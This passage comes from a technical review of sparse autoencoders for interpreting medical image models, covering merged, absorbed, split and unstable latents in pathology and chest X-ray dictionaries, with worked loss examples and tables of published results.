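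The method sorts each model's latents into 3,000 groups with similar directions, so that models with wider dictionaries don't get more chances to match. For a group g and a cell identity s, the quality Q is:

Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s)

Here ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's map, and U is a penalty for following other identities too. Some overlap is unavoidable because certain cells occur in the same places. Suppose the maps for plasma cells and B cells correlate at 0.5, and a group's activation correlates with the plasma-cell map at 0.6. If the group responds only to plasma cells, its correlation with the B-cell map should be about 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If that correlation is actually 0.45, the excess of 0.15 suggests the group also responds to B cells. If there were no other identities, Q would fall from 0.60 to 0.15.

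U is the root mean square of all the excesses, so the penalty for a single extra meaning is much smaller when there are many identities. If a group has an excess of 0.30 for one of 40 other identities and none for the rest, U is only 0.05 and Q falls by 0.14. So a group that clearly mixes two cell types can still score fairly well. The penalty also doesn't cover mixing with anything outside the list of identities, such as a fold or a staining difference.

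The penalty nevertheless changes which groups match. Without it, some groups were the best match for several identities, so the 52 identities matched 34 to 43 different groups, depending on the model. With it, they matched 46 to 51. Scoring single latents instead of groups changed each model's average by at most 0.008.

The eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, while the three models trained on ordinary images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. The difference varied greatly by cell type.

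| Cell identity | Pathology models | Ordinary-image models |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone-producing cells of the pancreas | Average correlation of 0.57 | Average correlation of 0.09 |
| T cells, fat cells, ovarian carcinoma cells | Good match (0.35 or higher) | Similarly good match |
| Mast cells and three other immune cell types | Almost no match (0.02–0.04) | Almost no match |

The failures on immune cells may be due to the embeddings as much as the autoencoders. The benchmark's tiles are 0.12 mm wide, and small, scattered cells may contribute little to an embedding that summarises the whole tile. But the embeddings also contained information that the groups did not capture. For 27 identities found in at least two sections, supervised probes reached average correlations of 0.33 to 0.54, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best groups.

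### Small tiles and whole radiographs

Clean latents may be easier to find in small tissue tiles than in whole radiographs, because a tile may contain little besides lymphocytes or muscle, while a chest X-ray always shows the heart, lungs and bones together. Pathology also provides far more training vectors. Qin and colleagues had about 16,000 tiles per patient, although tiles from the same slide often look alike.

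A method that builds each embedding from a few parts may also suit tissue. Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026) take up this idea in *Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*, which combines foundation models with sparse autoencoders. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) uses named latents to grade prostate cancer.

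A tile can contain many types of cell at once, which makes superposition less effective. The latent that mixed lymphocytes and tumour cells came from tiles of only 0.13 mm. A small tile can also leave out surrounding tissue that defines a concept.

The published results can't settle the question. *Histoscope*'s 82% comes from pathologists looking at panels of images, whereas Bouzid and colleagues' 1.8% is the share of latents above a threshold in an automatic text-based test. The studies also differ in their image models, dictionaries and selection of latents.

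A fair comparison would vary the field of view separately from the type of image. Researchers could train autoencoders on whole chest X-rays, small crops of them, large tissue regions and small tissue tiles. All four setups would need the same image model design, number of training vectors, expansion factor and number of active latents. Radiologists and pathologists would judge randomly chosen latents, using weakly activating images as well as the strongest ones, with latents from untrained models mixed in as a control. If the smaller views produced cleaner latents in both radiology and pathology, field of view would be the likely reason. If tissue latents were cleaner at both sizes, the more likely reason would be the tissue itself or how well the image models had learned to represent it.

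## Why one latent carries several concepts

Many mixed latents in medical dictionaries combine concepts that often occur together, such as an enlarged heart and edema, or lymphocytes and tumour cells. The training loss can be lower when one latent combines such concepts, even if the image model represents each one separately. Klotz and colleagues list this merging, known as feature composition, among the typical failures of sparse autoencoders. Mixing can also come from a dictionary that is too small, from the image model, or from the choice of patients.

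### When merging two findings lowers the loss

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that an L1 penalty encourages merging, because activating one latent for a common combination adds less to the penalty than activating two for its parts. In a small example, findings A and B have perpendicular directions of length one, the penalty weight λ is 0.1, and the dictionary has two latents. The latents can represent A and B separately, or A and "A with B", whose direction lies halfway between those of A and B.

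When a latent points exactly along a vector of length r, the best activation is r − λ/2, which is slightly too small because of shrinkage. The loss is then:

L = λr − λ²/4

A finding with its own latent has r = 1 and a loss of 0.098. When both findings are present, two separate latents give twice that loss, 0.195. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single merged latent gives a loss of only 0.139. But when finding B appears alone, the merged latent reconstructs it poorly, with a squared error of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.07.

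| Image shows | Loss with latents for A and B | Loss with latents for A and "A with B" |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| B alone | 0.098 | 0.568 |
| A and B | 0.195 | 0.139 |

Merging lowers the loss by 0.056 on every image with both findings and raises it by 0.471 on every image with B alone. It therefore gives the lower total loss once A and B appear together about 8.4 times as often as B appears alone, which means A is present in at least 89% of the images that show B.

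Edema and an enlarged heart occur together far too rarely for the loss, with these settings, to favour merging them completely into one latent. In the CheXpert labels tabulated in *C²A*, 26% of studies with edema also show an enlarged heart, which is 0.35 joint cases for every case of edema without an enlarged heart. Conversely, 49% of studies with an enlarged heart also show edema, a ratio of 0.96. The ratio is higher for consolidation, at 1.8, because 64% of studies with consolidation also show atelectasis, but the loss would still favour separate latents for these two findings.

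The threshold depends heavily on the penalty, however, falling to 1.5 with λ at 0.5 and rising to 85 with λ at 0.01. Latents can also partly merge. If A and B appear together as often as B appears alone, tilting B's latent about 3 degrees towards A lowers the total loss, because the loss falls more on images with both than it rises on images with B alone.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. If it has latents for A and B, a third latent can represent their combination, which lowers the loss on every joint image by 0.056 without raising it on the others. The third latent could instead represent a rare finding C, lowering the loss on each image of C from 1.0 to 0.098. Using it for the combination reduces the total loss more if joint images of A and B are more than about 16 times as common as images of C. An enlarged heart with edema could easily be that much more common than a deep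 brain stimulator. Till adds that the strengths of A and B vary, so a wide dictionary may use further latents for the same pair in different proportions.

### Experiments with known concepts

Artificial data can show whether training produces such combinations, because researchers know which concepts they put in. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built inputs from two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. When every input had one feature from each set, the autoencoders mostly learned the pairs. This is weak evidence of failure because, as they acknowledge, one could argue that pairs are the natural units of such data. When they then gave 75% of the inputs only one feature, more autoencoders learned the single features, but some still learned pairs.

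The example is also unusually small, with four features and only four possible pairs. Two sets of ten features would have 100 possible pairs, so each pair would be much rarer than either of its features. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to learn the single features in such cases, except perhaps where two of them nearly always occur together.

TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but a tight limit on active latents has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with 50 concepts, about 11 of them present at a time, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders on it with different limits.

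| Dictionary | Active latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with correlated concepts mixed | 5 | 2.73 |
| The 50 correct directions | 5 | 4.88 |

When only five latents can be active at once, an incorrect dictionary reconstructs the data better than the correct one. Training with this limit turned every latent into a mixture. A limit of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct, and a limit of 11 recovered the correct directions. Gradually raising the limit from 2 to 11 during training still left many latents wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 avoided this problem.

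A latent can also mix concepts that rarely occur together. In a smaller version of the experiment, latents picked up a negative component of any concept that tended to be absent when their own was present. *VisualCheXbert* (2021), a method for labelling chest X-rays from their reports, suggests that fractures and support devices may be such a pair. They seem to occur together less often than expected, perhaps because X-rays for fractures often come from emergency departments and those with devices from intensive care. A fracture latent with a negative device component would respond more weakly to a broken rib in a patient with a breathing tube. The images that activate it most strongly would all show fractures, so a name based on them would leave out the device component.

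Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose checking for mixed latents without labels, by measuring the average overlap between the directions of all pairs of latents. Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest when the limit on active latents matched the true number of concepts present. In Gemma 2, a language model, the check gave about the same limit as tests of how well single latents detect known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents. The same check would be useful for chest X-rays, where SAE-Rad and MedSAE activate only about 14 to 16 latents per image to represent the view, the patient's build, every device and any disease.

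### Other causes and how to test for them

A latent may carry several concepts because the dictionary has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with one latent on data with two concepts. When the second concept appeared only with the first, the latent's component of the second was about a quarter as large as its component of the first. This mixture gave a smaller error than representing one concept perfectly. When the two concepts were merely correlated, an autoencoder with a latent for each learned them correctly.

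To measure this in a real dictionary, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents and continued training, and also continued training a copy without them. If an old latent contains part of a concept that a new latent takes over, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. In Gemma 2, the old latents moved much more in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but they still moved somewhat at 65,536. The small first groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder, such as the 128-latent groups in Wesp and colleagues' dictionaries, are especially prone to this mixing.

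Researchers can test whether a narrow dictionary or the pressure to activate few latents caused a mixture by changing one setting at a time. If the mixture disappears when they add latents but keep the number of active ones the same, the dictionary was probably too narrow. If it disappears when they weaken the sparsity penalty or allow more active latents without adding latents, the pressure to activate few is the more likely cause.

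Mixing can also arise because one vector summarises the whole image. A catheter in the neck and wires in the breastbone appear in different places, so few patches contain both, but a class token can contain information about both. This may explain why Abdulaal and colleagues found a latent for catheters in the right jugular vein of patients with breastbone wires. Training a second autoencoder on patch vectors from the same layer and images would test this. If it has separate latents for catheters and wires, using one vector for the whole image probably contributed to the mixing.

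Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) compare the two levels more directly in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*. They train one autoencoder on whole-image vectors and another on patch vectors, then learn which patch latents best predict each whole-image latent. On photographs with labelled parts, these links matched each object type's known parts with an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on co-occurrence alone. Applied to chest X-rays, the method could show whether the catheter latent depends on one patch latent or two.

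Patch vectors also have a drawback. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that ordinary autoencoders trained on them underrepresent concepts that extend over neighbouring patches. An enlarged heart is such a concept, so moving to patches could replace mixed latents with fragmented ones. The loss of location may also matter less than it seems. In *C²A*, giving each of five chest findings its own weighted summary of the image raised the average AUC only from 0.887 to 0.889. A single summary can therefore carry most of the information needed to classify these findings, although this doesn't show that an autoencoder can separate them.

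Sometimes the image model has not separated the concepts, as may be the case for plasma cells and lymphocytes in PLUTO's early layers. A supervised probe on the original embedding can test for this, but the test set should include many images with only one of the two findings. Otherwise, a probe for edema could score well by detecting enlarged hearts. If the probe can distinguish the findings in such images, the embedding has the information and the autoencoder failed to isolate it. If it can't, training a different autoencoder on the same embeddings is unlikely to help, and researchers should try another layer or model.

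Checking which neurons two findings share cannot replace this test, because findings can share every neuron and still have perpendicular directions, which a probe would separate easily. In the CT models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied, heart findings and calcification in the lower chest shared neurons, while pleural effusion relied on others, but this alone doesn't show how similar the findings' directions are.

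### Devices that accompany disease

A shortcut is a cue that predicts a disease in the training data without being evidence of it, such as the chest drains that accompany pneumothorax. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) confirms on two chest X-ray collections that classifiers do worse without the images that show drains. If nearly all the pneumothorax images also show a drain, representing the two separately does little to improve the image model's predictions, and merging them into one latent adds little to the autoencoder's loss.

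Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Each of their 1,152 training X-rays showed either both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, so comparing latents with the labels could not distinguish a latent for pneumothorax from a latent for drains. Of the 12,288 latents in an autoencoder trained on Rad-DINO's output vectors, they selected the 120 that best separated the two groups of X-rays. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each latent and scored it from 0 to 10, in one run on whether it marked a tube or line, and in another on whether it marked any cue that is not evidence of pneumothorax.

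With a cut-off of 8, the first run identified 24 latents and the second 38. The descriptions include drains, ECG leads, text printed on the image and black borders. The results suggest that a dictionary can have distinct latents for drains even if the images used to select them never show a drain without the disease. But the scores depend on what a language model detected in the images, and a latent described as a drain latent could also respond to the collapsed lung beside the drain.

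To tell whether a latent responds to the disease, the device or both, researchers need images in which the two vary independently. Fel and colleagues' test set has 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, though they used it to test classifiers rather than individual latents. A classifier trained on the confounded images was 33.3% accurate on its worst group, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced images. Discouraging the classifier from using directions derived from the selected latents matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, so the latents as a group contained useful information about the shortcut. Measuring each latent's activation in the four groups would show which of them respond to the drain, the disease or both.

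Naming a latent from one hospital's images can mislead, because simple correlations depend on where the test images come from. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects pneumonia from lung opacities alone. At a hospital where pneumonia images usually carry a particular marker, the marker would correlate with the model's answers even though the model ignores it. The paper also reports artificial tests in which a cue's link to the label reversed between training and testing. A method based on correlation correctly identified the direction of the cue's effect only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for the paper's own method, which measures how the output changes when internal activations move along a concept's direction.

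### Unrelated things, combinations and syndromes

A latent can respond to either of two findings, only to their combination, or to a condition that causes both, such as heart failure. *VisualCheXbert* suggests heart failure as the reason edema and an enlarged central outline of the chest often occur together. The table shows how three idealised latents would respond to edema and an enlarged heart.

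| Latent | Edema only | Enlarged heart only | Both, from separate causes | Both, from heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either finding | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| The combination | Silent | Silent | Active | Active |
| Heart failure | Silent | Silent | Silent | Active |

A latent that activates when either of two findings is present is polysemantic in the usual sense, most clearly if the two are medically unrelated, like effusions and pacemakers. A latent that activates only when both are present has a definite meaning, but clinicians may have no use for it. Abdulaal and colleagues' latent for X-rays of women with no visible disease is an example, since no radiologist would report that combination as a single finding. Their latent for catheters and wires is closer to something clinicians recognise, because both are common after heart surgery.

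Whether a heart failure latent is a flaw depends on what people want from the dictionary. Clinicians have a name for heart failure, regard it as one condition and look for its signs together, so it can count as a single concept by the definition used here. Someone deciding on treatment might even find a list of separate findings less helpful. But a radiologist describing an image needs to know which signs are present, and edema can also come from kidney failure or lung injury. If the heart failure latent is the only one that responds to edema, the explanation for a patient with edema from another cause may be misleading or missing.

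It is reasonable to accept a syndrome latent if its component findings also have their own latents, and these stay active when the syndrome is present. The second condition matters because the combination latent in the worked example reduces the penalty only by replacing the latents for its parts, and their failure to activate is a form of absorption.

Labels for the individual findings aren't enough to tell a syndrome latent from a combination latent. The comparison needs an independent diagnosis of heart failure, such as one based on an ultrasound of the heart. Even then, it may show no difference, because a single X-ray doesn't always reveal the cause of edema. In that case the model could learn only the combination, and the image wouldn't justify labeling that latent "heart failure".

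### Different meanings at different strengths

The merged latent in the worked example has an activation of 1.36 when both findings are present and 0.66 when only B is. The images that activate it most strongly would all show both findings, and an automatic name would probably join the two, as many of MedSAE's names do. When B appears alone, the dictionary's only sign of it would be this latent at about half strength. A clinician who read "enlarged heart with edema: moderate" might think that both findings were mildly present when only one was present.

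Research on neurons suggests that the concept a neuron represents often varies with how strongly it activates. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examines 128 units from image classifiers over their full range of activation. About 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in that range, whereas earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had found 31%. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because examining more ranges gives more chances to find an unrelated concept. How the method divides activations into ranges may also have produced some poor labels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* studies language models and finds that the ranges for different concepts overlapped least in the neurons most important for a concept.

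How strongly a latent activates can also carry information. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes a small transformer that copies pairs of items and stores their order as a difference in strength rather than as a separate feature. Autoencoders trained on it had latents that indicated the order by how strongly they activated, not just by whether they were active. None of this work used medical images, but it suggests naming a medical latent separately at weak, middle and strong activations before combining the names.

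### The latents that account for most of the activation

An average over all latents treats one that is active on nearly every image the same as one that is rarely active. Zhang and Wang therefore developed Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) for language models. A latent's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ = |zᵢ| / Σⱼ |zⱼ|

1. Average each latent's dominance over many inputs, rank the latents and divide them into quarters.
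2. Sample latents from each quarter and have a language model describe them from strongly activating examples.
3. For each latent, choose one example with low, one with medium and one with high activation.
4. Give a judge the description and ask it to put the three examples in order of activation.

The score is the share of questions answered with exactly the right order, so guessing would give about 17%. To check the method, Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial latents and compared the correct description of each with one that reversed high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. An older test, based on predicting activation on a scale of ten, did so for 67, and tests based only on whether a latent is active did so for at most 22.

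They then applied it to more than 600 autoencoders and 28,000 latents.

| Type of autoencoder | Most dominant quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

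Across all types, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest averaged 64.1%. The dominant latents did worse in 65.2% of the autoencoders. The gap was small but persisted when the team allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that were active equally often, or changed the language models. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant gap, possibly because they had many more active latents.

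The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent.

Plain averages are therefore somewhat higher than the scores of the latents that account for most of the activation. For BatchTopK, the plain average of the four quarters is 65.9%. If the most dominant quarter accounted for 90% of the activation, the activation-weighted average would be 62.1%.

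Nobody has yet shown whether the same is true of medical images. The question is relevant because several medical dictionaries use BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, two of the types with a clear gap. The poor name of MAIRA-2's most active latent also suggests the same may be true of medical images.

Like the detection score, a medical version of DAME could still give a merged latent a perfect score. Given the description "enlarged heart with edema", a judge would probably rank images with both findings first, those with only an enlarged heart second, and those with neither last, which is the correct order.

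## Why several latents carry the same concept

Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Two latents can also look like duplicates for other reasons, each of which needs its own test. The chest X-ray examples below are illustrative.

| What looks like duplication | Example | Test that identifies it |
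|---|---|---|
| Near-identical directions | Two latents have almost the same effusion direction, but one is active in patients with a pacemaker and the other in patients without one | Small angle between the decoder directions |
| Splitting | One latent is active on left effusions and another on right effusions | Activations hardly overlap, and together they cover the effusion label |
| Absorption | An effusion latent is silent on large left effusions, which activate a different latent | The first latent's misses coincide with the second latent's activations |
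| Same vague name | Two latents have the name "abnormal lung base", but one responds to effusions and the other to atelectasis | Experts compare the images without seeing the names |

Exact copies of a latent should be rare. Zhang and Wang point out that if two latents were active on the same inputs at the same strength, one latent could replace both and reduce the sparsity penalty. Latents with nearly the same direction can remain if they are active in different contexts, a pattern they call feature sharding. In a dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M, for example, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding one direction or the other where neither latent was active had almost the same effect on the model's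 output.

The angle alone can't distinguish this pattern from splitting. Suppose the directions for left and right effusions each combine a shared effusion part with a perpendicular part for the side. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the two parts are equally long, and 0.8 if the side part is half as long as the shared part. The same kind of split could therefore fall above or below the 0.7 threshold.

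In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use labels to detect splitting. They train a simple classifier on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. In a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2, they found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". If half of effusions were on the left and half on the right, a perfect left-effusion latent would have an F1 of 0.67 for effusion, and adding a perfect right-effusion latent would raise this to 1. Splits can also follow severity, such as small and large effusions, or view, such as bedside and standing X-rays. They need not be a problem, since a radiologist often wants to know the side and size.

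A shared name is the weakest evidence that latents carry the same concept. The seventeen MAIRA-2 latents with the same description could represent one concept, or seventeen that the language model described too loosely to tell apart. An expert might see the difference. If not, the angle between the latents and the overlap of their activations can show whether they behave differently.

### An effusion latent that misses large left effusions

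Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems to work. In a made-up set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 show an effusion, and 40 of those effusions are large and on the left.

| X-rays | Number | General latent active | Large-left latent active | Either active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large left effusion | 40 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Any other effusion | 160 | 152 | 0 | 152 |
| No effusion | 800 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
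| **Precision for effusion** | | 152/160 = 0.95 | 38/40 = 0.95 | 190/200 = 0.95 |
| **Recall for effusion** | | 152/200 = 0.76 | 38/200 = 0.19 | 190/200 = 0.95 |

When the general latent is active, an effusion is nearly always present, but the latent is inactive for 48 effusions, including all 40 large left effusions. A clinician who relied on it would get no warning of some of the most serious cases.

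A detection test would hardly reveal that the latent misses almost a quarter of all effusions. A judge given the name "pleural effusion" who makes no visual mistakes would correctly classify about 95% of the activating images. The judge would also correctly classify about 94% of the 840 non-activating images, because only 48 of them show an effusion. The detection score would be about 0.95.

The loss favours absorption for the same reason that it can favour merging two findings, but absorption avoids the large error that merging causes when one finding appears alone. A large left effusion is always an effusion, so whenever one appears, a single latent whose direction combines both concepts can replace the two separate latents and reduce the penalty.

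Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that concept 1, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only alongside concept 0, present in 25%. The latent for concept 0 stopped responding whenever concept 1 was present, so it responded to only 80% of the inputs containing concept 0. The latent for concept 1 learned a direction that combined both concepts.

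They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2. One latent detected words starting with "S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short", which activated a different latent. To test whether the "short" latent carried the missing information, they trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active. Setting it to zero made the model worse at naming the first letter, far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

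Comparing decoder angles would have missed this case, because 0.12 is far below any usual threshold. Overlap between active positions isn't conclusive either. Zhang and Wang found that in 15.3% of pairs with similar directions, one latent's active positions lay largely within the other's, which they consider compatible with absorption. In another 21.5% of these pairs, the positions were largely separate. But when absorption is complete, as with "short", the two latents are never active together, and the same is true of latents for different concepts, such as left and right effusions. Only labels or a probe for the general concept can show that one of the latents should have been active.

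The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in their place.

### Why wider dictionaries split common findings

A wide dictionary has room for a separate latent for each combination of properties, and a sparsity penalty or limit favours such latents because fewer need to be active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six general latents, such as "blue" and "square", can represent each coloured shape with two active, while nine specific latents need only one active. Effusions with two possible sides and three sizes could likewise be represented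 by five general latents with two active, or six specific latents with one. Distinguishing bedside from standing X-rays as well would raise the counts to seven general latents with three active, or twelve specific latents with one.

Leask and colleagues tested what extra width adds by moving latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones for the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2. A transferred latent that reduced the reconstruction error added information the narrower dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error duplicated information already there. The angle between the transferred latent and the nearest existing one roughly predicted whether the error would fall or rise. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half as wide. Many of the others were finer versions of latents in the narrower dictionary, and some resembled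 several of its latents at once.

They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, which had to rebuild each direction from about four parts that were more general than the latent itself. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the specific latents were not simply sums of general ones. Similarly, a latent for large left effusions might combine "effusion", "left" and "large" with something that none of these describes.

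Rare findings can remain without a latent because they compete for spare latents with finer versions of common findings and with common combinations of findings. In a collection of 240,000 X-rays, a finding that appears in one of every 20,000 would be present in 12. Suppose a dedicated latent lowered the squared error by 1.0 on each of those 12 images. If 30% of the collection showed effusions, splitting the effusion latent would lower the total error more, even if it reduced the error by only 0.0002 per effusion image.

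*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a language-model dictionary that had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. According to the cited work, a dictionary might need a billion latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion words or word pieces.

Their alternative is to continue training an existing autoencoder on a narrower subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of sample text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general collection. After training on this text, the autoencoder covered more rare physics terms than one trained further on general text. Training repeatedly on the small sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format. A hospital could use the same method for rare lung diseases, but the autoencoder could likewise learn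 the quirks of a few images.

### Different training runs, different latents

If the data determined the latents, retraining should give the same dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate trainings on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and activations, ignoring the order and sign of the latents. Sparse autoencoders often fail to meet this standard, which older dictionary-learning methods often meet.

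Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language-model vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

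*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one run had a close match in the others. For image models, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared four runs on everyday photographs.

| Study | Model | Latents | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
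| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% found in at least 95% of the other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Average cosine similarity of 0.54 after matching |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and matching rules. Fel and colleagues take a similarity of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts change between runs. The same average could also result if every latent had a moderately similar partner. In Paulo and Belrose's data, though, latents fell into two clear groups, those with a close partner and those without one.

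The share of latents that appeared in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, it was still about 35% in Paulo and Belrose's smaller dictionaries. Many of these latents were hard to interpret, but one with a detection score of 0.87 responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no similar latent. A single dictionary can therefore miss concepts that another run on the same data would have found.

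Agreement was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The second result complicates the choice of settings, because allowing more active latents tends to reduce absorption. Paulo and Belrose also concluded from it that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another cause. In artificial data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, they confined 20 of the concepts to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because each run divided the plane differently. In chest X-rays, if the size and position of an effusion varied within such a plane, one run might learn separate latents for small and large effusions, while another might learn latents for different positions.

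Similarly, in GPT-2, the latents that rarely reappeared lay mostly in a limited set of dimensions that stayed much the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't explain every unstable latent.

Checking whether latents recur across runs can also reveal problems that their names don't show. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, although some still had high detection scores. But a clear latent for a rare disease could also fail this test, because rarer latents recur less often. In the trained GPT-2, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

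### Remedies and what they cost

Matryoshka training counters absorption by raising the loss when an early, general latent is wrongly inactive. Suppose an effusion and the detail "large and left" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the general effusion latent comes in an earlier group than the specific one. On a large left effusion, the early group's squared error is 1 if the general latent is active, because the detail is still missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Wesp and colleagues' loss averages the error over four groups, so leaving the general latent inactive adds at least 0.25, more than the 0.056 saved by using one latent instead of two in the merging example.

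This protection disappears if both latents are in the same group. Small early groups are prone to mixing, so fewer gaps may also mean more mixed latents.

The sparsity rule also affects whether several latents carry the same concept. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

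| Rule | Active latents | Variance rebuilt | Latents in nearly every run | Latents in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable dictionaries rebuilt the vectors less accurately. To avoid this trade-off, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several TopK runs, removed near-copies, kept the latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and rebuilt the vectors almost as well. But the method requires several full training runs, and keeping only the latents that recur most often could remove those for rare findings.

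Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder as a remedy for image models. It clusters the training vectors, then requires each latent's direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and reconstructed 89.3% of the variance, about the same as TopK (89.5%).

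In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute this explanation. The archetypal runs all started from the same directions, the cluster centres, whereas the ordinary runs started from different random ones. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting directions and measured the distance between two trained dictionaries, where 0 means identical.

| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance rebuilt, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance rebuilt, Pythia-160M |
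|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable and rebuilt the vectors better than the archetypal one. Archetypal runs on Pythia-160M that started from different random directions also ended up further apart than ordinary runs (0.35 compared with 0.17).

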